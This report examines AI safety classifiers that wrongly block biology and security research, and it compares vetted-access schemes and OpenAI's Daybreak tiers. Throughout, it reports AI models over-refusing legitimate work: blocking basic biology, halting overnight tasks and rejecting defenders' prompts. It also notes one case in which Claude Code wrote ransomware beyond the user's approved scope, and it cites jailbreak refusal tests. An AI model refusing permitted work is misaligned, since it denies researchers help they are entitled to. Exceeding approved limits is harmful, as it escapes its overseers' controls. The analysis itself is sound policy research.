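*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 around the time of the model's launch. The safety classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology, so its blocking did not match the level of hazard. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics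 or computer security. Anthropic had intended to block almost all biology at launch and has since narrowed the classifier, so these figures describe a temporary policy.

### Comparable evidence from cybersecurity

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with real defenders' questions. Its 2,390 prompts came from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from authorised defensive work. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of prompts overall, a figure that includes answers too vague to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

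The models refused some of the most useful tasks most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them. Some of that difference could come from what the students wanted done. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as equivalent in meaning, but the overall refusal rate implies that only about one prompt in 20 contained such words and that the comparison group was all the rest, including the log questions.

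The models seem to have refused prompts that broadly resembled an attack, which is a problem for defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from alarming words and claims of authorisation alone, they did little better than chance (a score of 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Using a numerical summary of each prompt's overall meaning raised the score to 0.827.

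The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. To test whether the statement caused the extra refusals, Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without it, and the refusal rate for this group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, if they rewrote only refused prompts, some of the fall could be chance, because a model may answer on a second attempt what it refused on the first. Some distrust is reasonable, because a model cannot check a claim of authorisation. But a defender's AI agent usually has standing instructions that describe its role and permissions, and these could make refusals more likely.

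Later models vary even more. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested models on offensive tasks against simulated American infrastructure and found refusal rates from zero to 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 never refused in one group of trials, although it refused about a third of RefusalBench's harmless protein requests. A model's strictness in biology thus poorly predicts its strictness in cybersecurity.

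*MobileCybench* (2026) comes closest to measuring interrupted work. It tests whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in mobile apps. Refusals affected 66 of the 471 runs for which the researchers had transcripts. In 11 of these, the agent still produced a working exploit, either because it had saved one before the block or carried on afterwards. The other 55 counted as failures. Some of them might have failed anyway, and the researchers did not estimate how the agents would have done without the blocks. Developers also block exploit development on purpose, so most of these interruptions were probably intended.

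*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to banning whole topics. A developer would consider how much an answer contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the help is, how much defenders would gain, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The developer would ignore the user's stated purpose. This approach would help the students, whose requests had high defensive value, but it would not distinguish a security tester from a criminal who asks for the same exploit.

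### Reports from individual researchers

Benchmarks measure how often models refuse, but not what happens to the research afterwards. Individual reports give some idea, although people with a grievance are more likely to write them.

A researcher in Nigeria wanted to design a vaccine against Lassa fever after the government called for one. The researcher planned to use the genomes of local virus strains to choose fragments that the immune system might recognise, and display them on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help. DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher reports that the design is finished and ready to test.

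The refusals made the researcher switch models but did not stop the project, and they would not have stopped a dangerous one either. The case is consistent with the benchmarks, since Lassa virus requires the highest level of laboratory containment and the Claude models in RefusalBench refused every request in that hazard group. Nobody has tested the vaccine yet, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's advice was any good.

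In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a Brazilian academic described leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on a research task overnight, with a deadline approaching in August. Codex stopped with a warning about biological risk. The academic then asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning. The academic uses such tools for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning, but did not describe the task, so readers cannot judge whether the filter made a mistake. The post is good evidence that a block can come without notice and withhold everything, including the harmless parts.

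In one reply, a virologist in Taiwan reported that OpenAI's system blocked a question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during infection with an enterovirus. That looks like basic cell biology, and the block is hard to defend if the account is accurate. A diabetes researcher complained of a delay at every turn of the conversation, which refusal rates don't measure. An immunology student in the United States estimated that the restrictions affected half of their work. Several of these people could not get trusted access through a personal account.

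The Next Web mentions a potentially more serious case, in which Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. Even a short delay could matter in an outbreak, but the account is second-hand and does not show that the response suffered.

Security researchers have reported similar trouble with Claude Code. According to PiunikaWeb, Tim Becker tried in April to resume several exploit-development sessions and got an error each time. Earlier messages in a session could cause the system to reject a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to start again. A benchmark that sends one question at a time would miss these refusals. Becker also argued that serious attackers run their own models and would not reveal a zero-day to Anthropic. That is plausible for the most careful attackers,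 but Anthropic's biological misuse cases suggest that some sophisticated users take the risk.

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes one case that gives a rare indication of how long a block can last. Helton, who works on simulated attacks, asked Claude Code about configuration options for git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Claude Code refused and pointed to Anthropic's verification programme, which approved Helton a few days after registration. Claude Code then wrote ransomware for Helton, although the approval explicitly excluded it.

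Complaints continued when Fable 5 came out in June. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said it refused even to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to get a user switched to the weaker model. AIChief reports that Suiche thought the filter worked mainly by keyword, though he found this understandable so early on. But Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions in the anonymous exam test, which is evidence against the keyword explanation. The classifier may have been reacting to practical tasks more than to vocabulary.

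### How developers have replied

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards stop some legitimate work. At Fable 5's launch, it said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). The rate may be much higher among specialists. In August, Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and promised to let researchers use it through trusted access. It defended the broad filter by arguing that the model could give an attacker significant uplift and that misuse could be catastrophic.

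This is a reasonable argument for being cautious with a new and very capable model. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which refused more than twice as many harmless protein requests as its predecessor without refusing any more of the most hazardous ones. Anthropic could reply that a broader filter is harder for attackers to trick. RefusalBench did not test disguised requests, so its results don't rule this out, but the claim would need evidence.

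According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also apologised for its handling of Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development and decided to make them visible to users. A visible refusal is annoying, but a researcher who sees one knows to try another tool. Someone who unknowingly gets a weaker answer may rely on it.

In its warning to the Brazilian academic, OpenAI invited eligible researchers to apply for trusted access. That is adequate for people who qualify, provided they are approved before the deadline.

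### What nobody has measured

No published study has measured how much research these refusals delay. A refusal rate counts a question that a scientist rephrases in ten seconds the same as an overnight task that fails before a deadline. Developers could learn more by randomly assigning verified researchers to a restricted or an unrestricted model and comparing how long they take to finish the same work. Surveys could also identify projects that researchers had moved to another model or dropped.

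The harm that refusals prevent is even harder to measure. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) describes Anthropic's suspected misuse cases. The scientists had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, but the cases do not show whether they got the same help elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 risky requests. BioTIER did not measure the accuracy of the answers, so the figure does not show how much a refused attacker could gain by switching models.

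## What makes a user trustworthy enough for access

Developers could spare legitimate researchers many of these refusals if they knew whom to trust. But "trusted" can mean that the developer knows who a person is, that a recognised institution employs them, that someone has authorised their work, that they mean no harm, or that they can keep other people from using their account. A person can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others; for example, a well-known professor may share a login with a whole laboratory, and a careful amateur may have no employer.

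### Five components of trust

| Component | Evidence a developer can ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government ID, live selfie, video call | What the person will do |
| Institutional standing | Institutional email, publications, an employer's biosafety committee | Whether the employer knows how the person uses the model |
| Authorised purpose | Grant documents, a penetration-testing contract, a biosafety officer's approval | Whether the person will keep to that work |
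| Good intent | Past conduct; how well the person's requests fit the stated project | Most of the question |
| Secure access | Multi-factor login, security controls, a list of who can use the account | Whether an approved user will pass answers on |

A commercial identity check costs under $2 per user, according to Wybitul. Confirming a user's name doesn't guarantee that they are honest, but it gives investigators a lead after an attack and may deter people who would misuse a model only if they could do so anonymously. It also creates a record of which scientist asked which sensitive question, and Wybitul warns that such records could leak or be used for surveillance. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) cite an expert they interviewed who said that some scientists may not want to identify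 themselves because they fear that their research interests will lose them funding or expose them to intimidation.

An institutional email address shows that a university or company has given someone an account, but not what they work on. In the application for *Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI therefore asks for verifiable authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, as well as proof of affiliation.

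OpenAI also requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. This would flag a marketing agency that asked to engineer viruses, but a competent impostor can write a plausible project description. Better evidence comes from someone other than the applicant, such as a funder, a biosafety officer or, in cybersecurity, the owner of the system under test. A penetration tester's job title doesn't authorize them to attack a company's systems without that company's agreement.

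Nobody can check intent directly, so developers have to infer it from things that tend to go with it, such as a criminal record, years of responsible work, or a mismatch between a person's stated project and their actual requests. A malicious applicant has an incentive to supply the same documents as an honest one, and an honest applicant may change after approval because of a grievance, a debt or a threat. Although a bad record is strong evidence against an applicant, a clean one is only weak evidence in their favour, because almost everyone has one, including most people who will later cause serious harm.

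A thief could also take over a well-intentioned user's account. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access. For sensitive pathogen data, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends "trusted research environments", in which approved users bring their code to the data and can take away only results that have passed a risk check. This would greatly reduce what someone could take with a stolen login.

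### Wybitul's access controls

The proposals for vetted access differ in which of these components they rely on and who does the checking. Wybitul's starts from the content of the answer and works in four steps:

1. The developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. They split broad topics into parts, because growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, cultivating it, purifying it and running specialised equipment, and some of these parts are more useful to attackers than others.
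2. They choose a check for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology needs none, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to and looks up whether the user has the right credential.
4. If the user lacks it, the system can refuse and name the missing credential. When it is unsure of the category, it can let the model write the answer but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

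The international treaty on chemical weapons offers some precedent for the first step, since it lists the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons. Splitting topics this finely also makes it harder to get around a restriction by breaking a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, because an attacker would need credentials for the pieces too. Wybitul concedes that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that legitimate work requires.

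Wybitul argues that legitimate users can only gain if a developer demands credentials just for requests it would otherwise refuse, since they can either accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. That is right about users, but safety is unharmed only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, which Wybitul assumes developers can arrange. A biosafety certificate is evidence that its holder knows how to handle a pathogen without an accident. It is little evidence of what the holder intends to do, and the skills it certifies would help an attacker.

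The third step needs a reliable way to recognise categories. Existing classifiers could do this, but they are usually weaker than the main model, and attackers can exploit that difference. Training a separate model for each combination of credentials would be safer but too expensive. Wybitul therefore suggested storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own small module inside one model. For example, the system could detect when a virology module switched on and then check the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to the model's virology knowledge.

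This was only an idea in 2025, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) has since tested a version of it on models with up to 5 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model with 800 million parameters learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as separable capabilities, in addition to general training on web text, code and scientific papers. The method gave a better balance between removing a capability and preserving the rest than filtering the training data, fine-tuning separate copies of a model, or unlearning did. The leading commercial models are much larger, so it is still unclear whether their knowledge would separate as cleanly.

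### Know Your Scientist

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) doubt that anyone can classify the outputs of biological design tools well enough. Software can compare a new protein with known toxins, but it can't reliably predict whether a truly novel design would be harmful. They propose that the company hosting a tool put more weight on who the user is. They model this on the "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking, which require banks to verify customers' identities before serving them and to monitor for suspicious transactions.

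In the first of the scheme's three tiers, a researcher applies through their institution, which may be a university, a hospital research centre, a government laboratory or a company. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, assesses the proposed use, and vouches for the researcher to the host. The host decides which institutions it trusts and sets stricter requirements for riskier tools. It might accept most universities for a small protein model, but require a biosafety committee and a good compliance record for a tool that designs whole genomes. The host refuses anyone on the US government's sanctions, terrorism or export-control lists and anyone with a conviction for a biological weapons offence.

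The second tier screens what the tool produces. Software flags designs that look like known pathogens or have hazardous functions, and a reviewer compares them with the user's declared project. Someone developing an influenza vaccine will naturally generate proteins that resemble parts of the influenza virus. If someone who claims to study mitochondrial genomes generates the same proteins, the host investigates further.

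In the third tier, the host looks for suspicious patterns over a longer period, and a human reviews each case before anyone loses access. Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they had removed, so that a banned user could not simply move to another tool. An institution that repeatedly vouched for bad users could lose access for all its staff.

The proposal's main strength is that institutions know things a developer can't easily find out. A head of department has probably met the applicant, seen their laboratory and read their grant proposals. But Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the institution can't see much of what a researcher does with the tool afterwards, while the host can, so they want both to share responsibility.

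Institutions also have little incentive to vouch for outsiders. Feldman and colleagues would let them sponsor independent researchers, but the sponsor takes the blame for any misuse and may gain little from the research. Many universities would probably decline even if they trusted the applicant. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, which seems a mistake, because it may reflect only a cautious legal department or the applicant's lack of connections. Combined with a shared blacklist, this policy could let one institution's refusal exclude an applicant everywhere, and Feldman and colleagues leave appeals procedures to each host.

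### NTI's managed access framework

Carter and Butchello also discuss biological tools, drawing on six case studies and further interviews with 15 experts. They scale the checks to the tool's risk and to whether the user downloads it or only uses it on the developer's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | To download the full model | To use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
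| 2, low | General model trained on many kinds of protein or genome, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate user | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Also needs a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested with new laboratory data | Also needs a specific project | Also needs a reason for access |

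To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and some connection to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. A user who must give a reason for access also needs stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID, and must show that they belong to the scientific community. Publications or conference talks are enough to show this, and a reasonable explanation may be too. If access is for a specific project, the developer checks funding documents or institutional oversight, or contacts someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

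The framework lowers the required checking by one level when the developer hosts the tool and can monitor its use. Hosting also helps researchers who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. But the lower requirement makes sense only if the monitoring works, and Carter and Butchello describe many monitoring methods as underdeveloped. Until these methods improve, a developer has good reason to ask even hosted users of a level 4 tool for a specific project.

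This proposal gives more weight to equity than the other two do. Carter and Butchello point out that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They want criteria flexible enough to allow for this, and one of their interviewees wanted a human to assess applications instead of an automated system. Flexibility makes decisions less consistent, since two reviewers may disagree about what counts as a reasonable explanation. Carter and Butchello accept that decisions will ultimately depend on the "good-faith judgments" of whoever makes them.

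Many academic developers may have neither the staff nor the motive to run such checks. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who sits on promotion committees, warns that these committees reward scientists for releasing code and weights openly and would give little credit for a managed release. Shared platforms could take over some of the checking from individual laboratories. A month after the framework came out, Yassif wrote for NTI that its next steps were a demonstration platform and clearer risk tiers.

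The three proposals are compatible. A developer could use Wybitul's categories to decide which outputs need a check, use NTI's levels to decide how thorough the check should be, and have research institutions carry out part of it. Marshall and colleagues come close to this combination, since they want verified researchers with access to dual-use biology to work under institutional oversight. They add that a developer could still withhold material on the most tightly controlled pathogens from verified researchers.

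### What laboratories and DNA suppliers already do

US law has long controlled access to "select agents", which are especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. As Feldman and colleagues describe the system, federal law determines which agents are on the list and who may never handle them. A laboratory that wants to work with them must register, name a responsible official and control access to its stocks. The Department of Justice conducts a security risk assessment of the individuals involved, and the laboratory then decides whom to let in.

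This arrangement assigns each check to whoever has the information for it. The government has criminal records, and the laboratory knows what its staff are working on. An AI developer has neither, but it does see every request. The comparison does not extend to custody, because a laboratory can lock its vials in a freezer and count them, while a model's answer can be copied any number of times without anyone noticing a loss.

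Companies that make DNA to order have a problem more like the AI developer's, because they serve thousands of distant customers and must judge both the product and the buyer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these companies' screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. Screening began as a voluntary effort by private organisations.

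A 2024 US framework required suppliers to assess every customer's identity but verify legitimacy only when an order contained a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, according to a guide from the Center for Health Security (2025). Wybitul's scheme likewise applies light checks to most people and stricter ones to those who ask for something hazardous. US health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends verifying everyone who receives a sequence of concern and recording each transfer.

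The Center for Health Security advises manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory, to verify both the buyer and the buyer's institution. It also advises them to confirm that the institution will help ensure that only legitimate people use the machine. A developer who gives a whole laboratory access to a permissive model needs much the same assurance.

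The White House replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA letters), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution, much like the penalty in *Know Your Scientist*. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that a federal agency will now test the screening systems, whereas the government used to rely mainly on suppliers' assurances. But the policy applies only to buyers with federal life-science funding, and it doesn't take full effect until October 2027.

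Carter and Butchello modelled their checks on those of DNA suppliers. For a high-risk order, a supplier often asks for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and a biosafety officer's signature. Even the highest level of NTI's framework requires less, on the grounds that a biological tool produces only information. Someone still has to make the molecule, which gives a supplier another chance to stop them. This is a fair argument for lighter checks on the design tool, but it is weaker where suppliers can skip their own check, as the new US policy still allows for private customers, and cybersecurity has no equivalent second check.

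These precedents are good evidence that such checks are practical, but much weaker evidence that the checks stop attackers, because a malicious customer who gives up leaves no trace and one who succeeds may go undetected. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that suppliers still need to verify customers more consistently.

### How sure a developer has to be

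No check removes all doubt about a user, so a developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. A simple rule is to admit a user when

*B* > *p* × Δ × *H*

- *B* is the benefit of giving this user the extra capability, compared with leaving them on the restricted model.
- *p* is the chance that the user, or someone who gets hold of the user's account, will attempt serious misuse.
- Δ is how much the extra capability raises the chance that the attempt succeeds.
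- *H* is the harm if it does.

The break-even value of *p* is *B* / (Δ × *H*), which can vary widely, as two invented examples show. Suppose access is worth $20,000 to a security tester, a successful attack would cost $10 million, and the model raises an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points. Then Δ × *H* is $1 million, and the developer should admit the tester if the chance of misuse is below 2%. Now suppose access is also worth $20,000 to a biologist, but a successful attack would cause an epidemic costing $1 trillion, and the model raises the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points. Then Δ × *H* is $1 billion, and the break-even point falls to 1 in 50,000.

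A developer could plausibly learn from experience whether its security testers meet the first standard. If none of *n* similar users has misused a model, the true rate of misuse is probably below about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The developer would therefore need about 150 testers, none of whom had misused the model, to show that their rate is under 2%. To show that the rate among biologists is under 1 in 50,000, it would need 150,000 biologists with the same record, and it would also have to be sure of noticing any misuse.

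Vetting has to be far more effective for the biologists than for the testers. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is malicious. The testers would meet the 2% standard without any vetting. A $2 identity check would still be worth its price, because it needs to prevent only 0.2% of the expected harm of $1,000 per applicant. For the biologists, the expected harm is $1 million per applicant, 50 times the benefit, so vetting would have to turn away 49 of every 50 malicious applicants while admitting nearly all the honest ones. No check of credentials could achieve that if more than one in 50 of the malicious applicants were scientists with real credentials and real projects.

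The developer can instead reduce Δ by giving approved users less. If withholding the few most dangerous methods from the biologists cut Δ to one-fiftieth of its former value, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the biologists would just meet it without any vetting. In biology, a developer may therefore gain more from deciding carefully what each tier contains than from asking applicants for another document.

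The benefit of giving a user access matters as much as the risk. This is one reason differential-access schemes put the makers of major operating systems in the top tier, even if their staff are no more honest than anyone else.

The rule has serious weaknesses. As with the decision to restrict a whole model, nobody has firm values for the probability or the harm. The people who benefit from access are also mostly not those who would die in an epidemic, and some would object to weighing one group's benefits against the other's deaths. A developer applying the rule may also count its own revenue as part of the benefit, or exaggerate *p* because a scandal would hurt it more than losing one customer.

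The rule still helps identify what people disagree about. Two people who disagree about admitting a virologist may agree about the virologist's character and differ only over how much the model would add to what is freely available (Δ). As open-weight models improve, Δ falls, and the case for admitting more people gets stronger.

### A self-taught bug hunter

A self-taught hacker who works alone and lives on bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, can prove their identity but has no institution to vouch for them. If a developer applied *Know Your Scientist* to cybersecurity, this person would need a sponsor. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme's users as "qualifying security professionals", which may or may not include them.

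A bounty hunter's record of accepted reports is better evidence than an employer's letter, because each company that paid has confirmed that the flaw was real and that the hunter disclosed it. The rules of a bounty programme also specify which systems participants may attack, so they can be evidence of an authorised purpose. The record isn't conclusive, since a hunter could report some flaws and sell others. But with such a record, the chance of misuse is plausibly well under 2%, and on the first set of figures the developer should admit the hunter.

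The answer changes for a model that can break into fully updated browsers. If *H* were $1 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even point would be 1 in 5,000, and a few dozen good reports can't show that the risk is below that. The security of the hunter's home computer would also matter more, since thieves would have a strong reason to break into it. A developer could reasonably give the hunter help with exploits for ordinary web applications and keep the strongest model for people with better-protected systems. A beginner with no record could start by searching source code for flaws, which the public Fable 5.1 already allows, and apply again after reporting some.

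### A virologist without a well-known institution

A virologist at a small laboratory in West Africa might want to design a vaccine against Lassa fever, like the Nigerian researcher whom ChatGPT and Claude refused to help. Under Wybitul's scheme, the virologist may need a biosafety certificate that no authority in the country issues. Wybitul proposes that developers approve such people by hand until they agree on equivalents with regional authorities. *Know Your Scientist* handles the case less well, because some of its suggested signs of a trustworthy institution, such as federally funded research, are American, and a foreign university has little reason to sponsor a stranger.

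The developer lacks evidence about the virologist, which is different from having evidence against them. A reviewer who treats a missing certificate as a warning sign will overestimate *p* for most scientists in poorer countries. NTI's framework avoids this mistake best, because it lets reviewers accept a publication, a video call or a conversation with a colleague in place of a famous employer. A front organisation can fake some of these, so the reviewer has to look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a publication record that goes back many years or a public health agency that knows the laboratory.

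The benefit may also be unusually large. Few people work on Lassa fever, and those who do are often near the outbreaks. If access were worth $1 million instead of $20,000, the break-even point in the biological example would rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000. The developer can lower the risk further by granting access only for this project, so that the virologist gets help choosing fragments for the vaccine but no help altering the virus.

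### A credentialed insider

The hardest applicant to judge is a scientist at a respected laboratory who has a genuine grant, a biosafety certificate and a secure computer, and who intends to cause harm. This person passes every check in all three proposals. An insider like this has probably misused a physical pathogen before. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

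Feldman and colleagues concede that no system of access control fully solves the insider problem. Their behavioural monitoring would give a host some chance of noticing an insider whose requests drifted from the declared project, but a patient insider could keep their requests within it. If the project involved a dangerous virus, they would have good reasons to ask most of the questions an attacker needs answered.

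A developer can make the insider's task harder by requiring a second person to approve the most sensitive work, as DNA suppliers do when they ask for a biosafety officer's signature. The insider would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague. This approval helps only if the colleague understands the request and has time to read it, so it suits a few high-risk projects better than thousands of daily questions.

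For the most dangerous material, the developer can decide not to rely on trust at all. Marshall and colleagues would keep such content out of training data and have models refuse almost everyone who asks for it. An insider who obtained a method for making a virus more transmissible could do so much harm that no vetting would justify the risk.

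## Access programmes for cybersecurity work

OpenAI's programme for security work is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Both relax safeguards further for organisations that prove more about themselves. They differ most in what they offer individuals.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Safeguards interrupted security work less often for individuals who passed an automated identity check. Anyone who needed a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only group. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

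In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company had trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, the model for the highest tiers, to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also gave the model to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

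In its April announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to decide who gets access using clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This principle is easier to follow for a model with slightly relaxed restrictions than for a very permissive one, and OpenAI still chooses the users of its most permissive models case by case.

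OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how responses differed by access level. The first sample request was to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a common piece of web software. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 either triggered a warning or declined and offered a tool for checking which versions were vulnerable. For a vetted user, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and reported that it had broken into the test service.

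The levels therefore separated proving a flaw on a private copy from attacking a live system. This separation is weaker than it appears, because someone who has the exploit from the first request may be able to run it against a live website without the model's help. The restriction still keeps an attacker from using the model to automate the rest of the work, including identifying targets and adapting the exploit to each one.

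OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders of critical infrastructure. ITPro reported that in June the company launched a partner programme that let security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their own products and services. In August OpenAI reorganised access into the current two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around some general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse fewer security requests.

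### What Blue and Red unlock

Approval for a tier does not relax the safeguards on every model. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak gives the current rules:

| Model | Without approval | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
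| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A few customers also still have GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI will remove from its programming interface in February 2027.

The help page does not explain why Blue leaves GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place, but OpenAI may be widening access in stages, as it planned to do with the first Astra. When it rated that model Critical in September, OpenAI said a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first and Blue users would follow. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI says it is still working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

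Caution about Blue makes sense because individuals can join it. Without the filters, Astra's trained refusals would be the main barrier to a Blue user misusing a model that can break into a fully updated browser. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, which is a lot if there is no other safeguard.

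The drawback is that Blue users may fall further behind with each release. None of the GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 models in the table has relaxed safeguards for users who have only Blue, so they must choose between OpenAI's newest models and fewer refusals.

Even organisations in Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks if malicious users obtained it. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that it belongs to the Astra line. The older GPT-5.6-Cyber reached only the High threshold, so OpenAI had less reason to worry about giving it to every Red organisation.

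### The completion-rate test

What Red adds is clearest in OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, which included ways around a login and ways to gain extra privileges on a machine. The full results also cover the older GPT-5.5-Cyber:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

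Sol's two results differ only slightly because the model refuses nearly all of these requests even without the filters. OpenAI did not give the number of requests. If there were 400, the half-point difference would be two answers, so it could easily be chance.

The filters may still have flagged most of the requests that Sol would have refused anyway. OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6-Cyber with the filters switched on to find out how much they can stop by themselves, and its announcement includes no results from such a test.

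For this kind of work, a developer has to change what the model itself will do. OpenAI did so by training a separate model, but a single model can also learn to treat users differently. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, the company trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high risk.

Blue is meant for more ordinary tasks, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. The React exploit from May is a borderline case, and vetted users could already get it without a specialised model. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that new customers make the same request to check that their access works.

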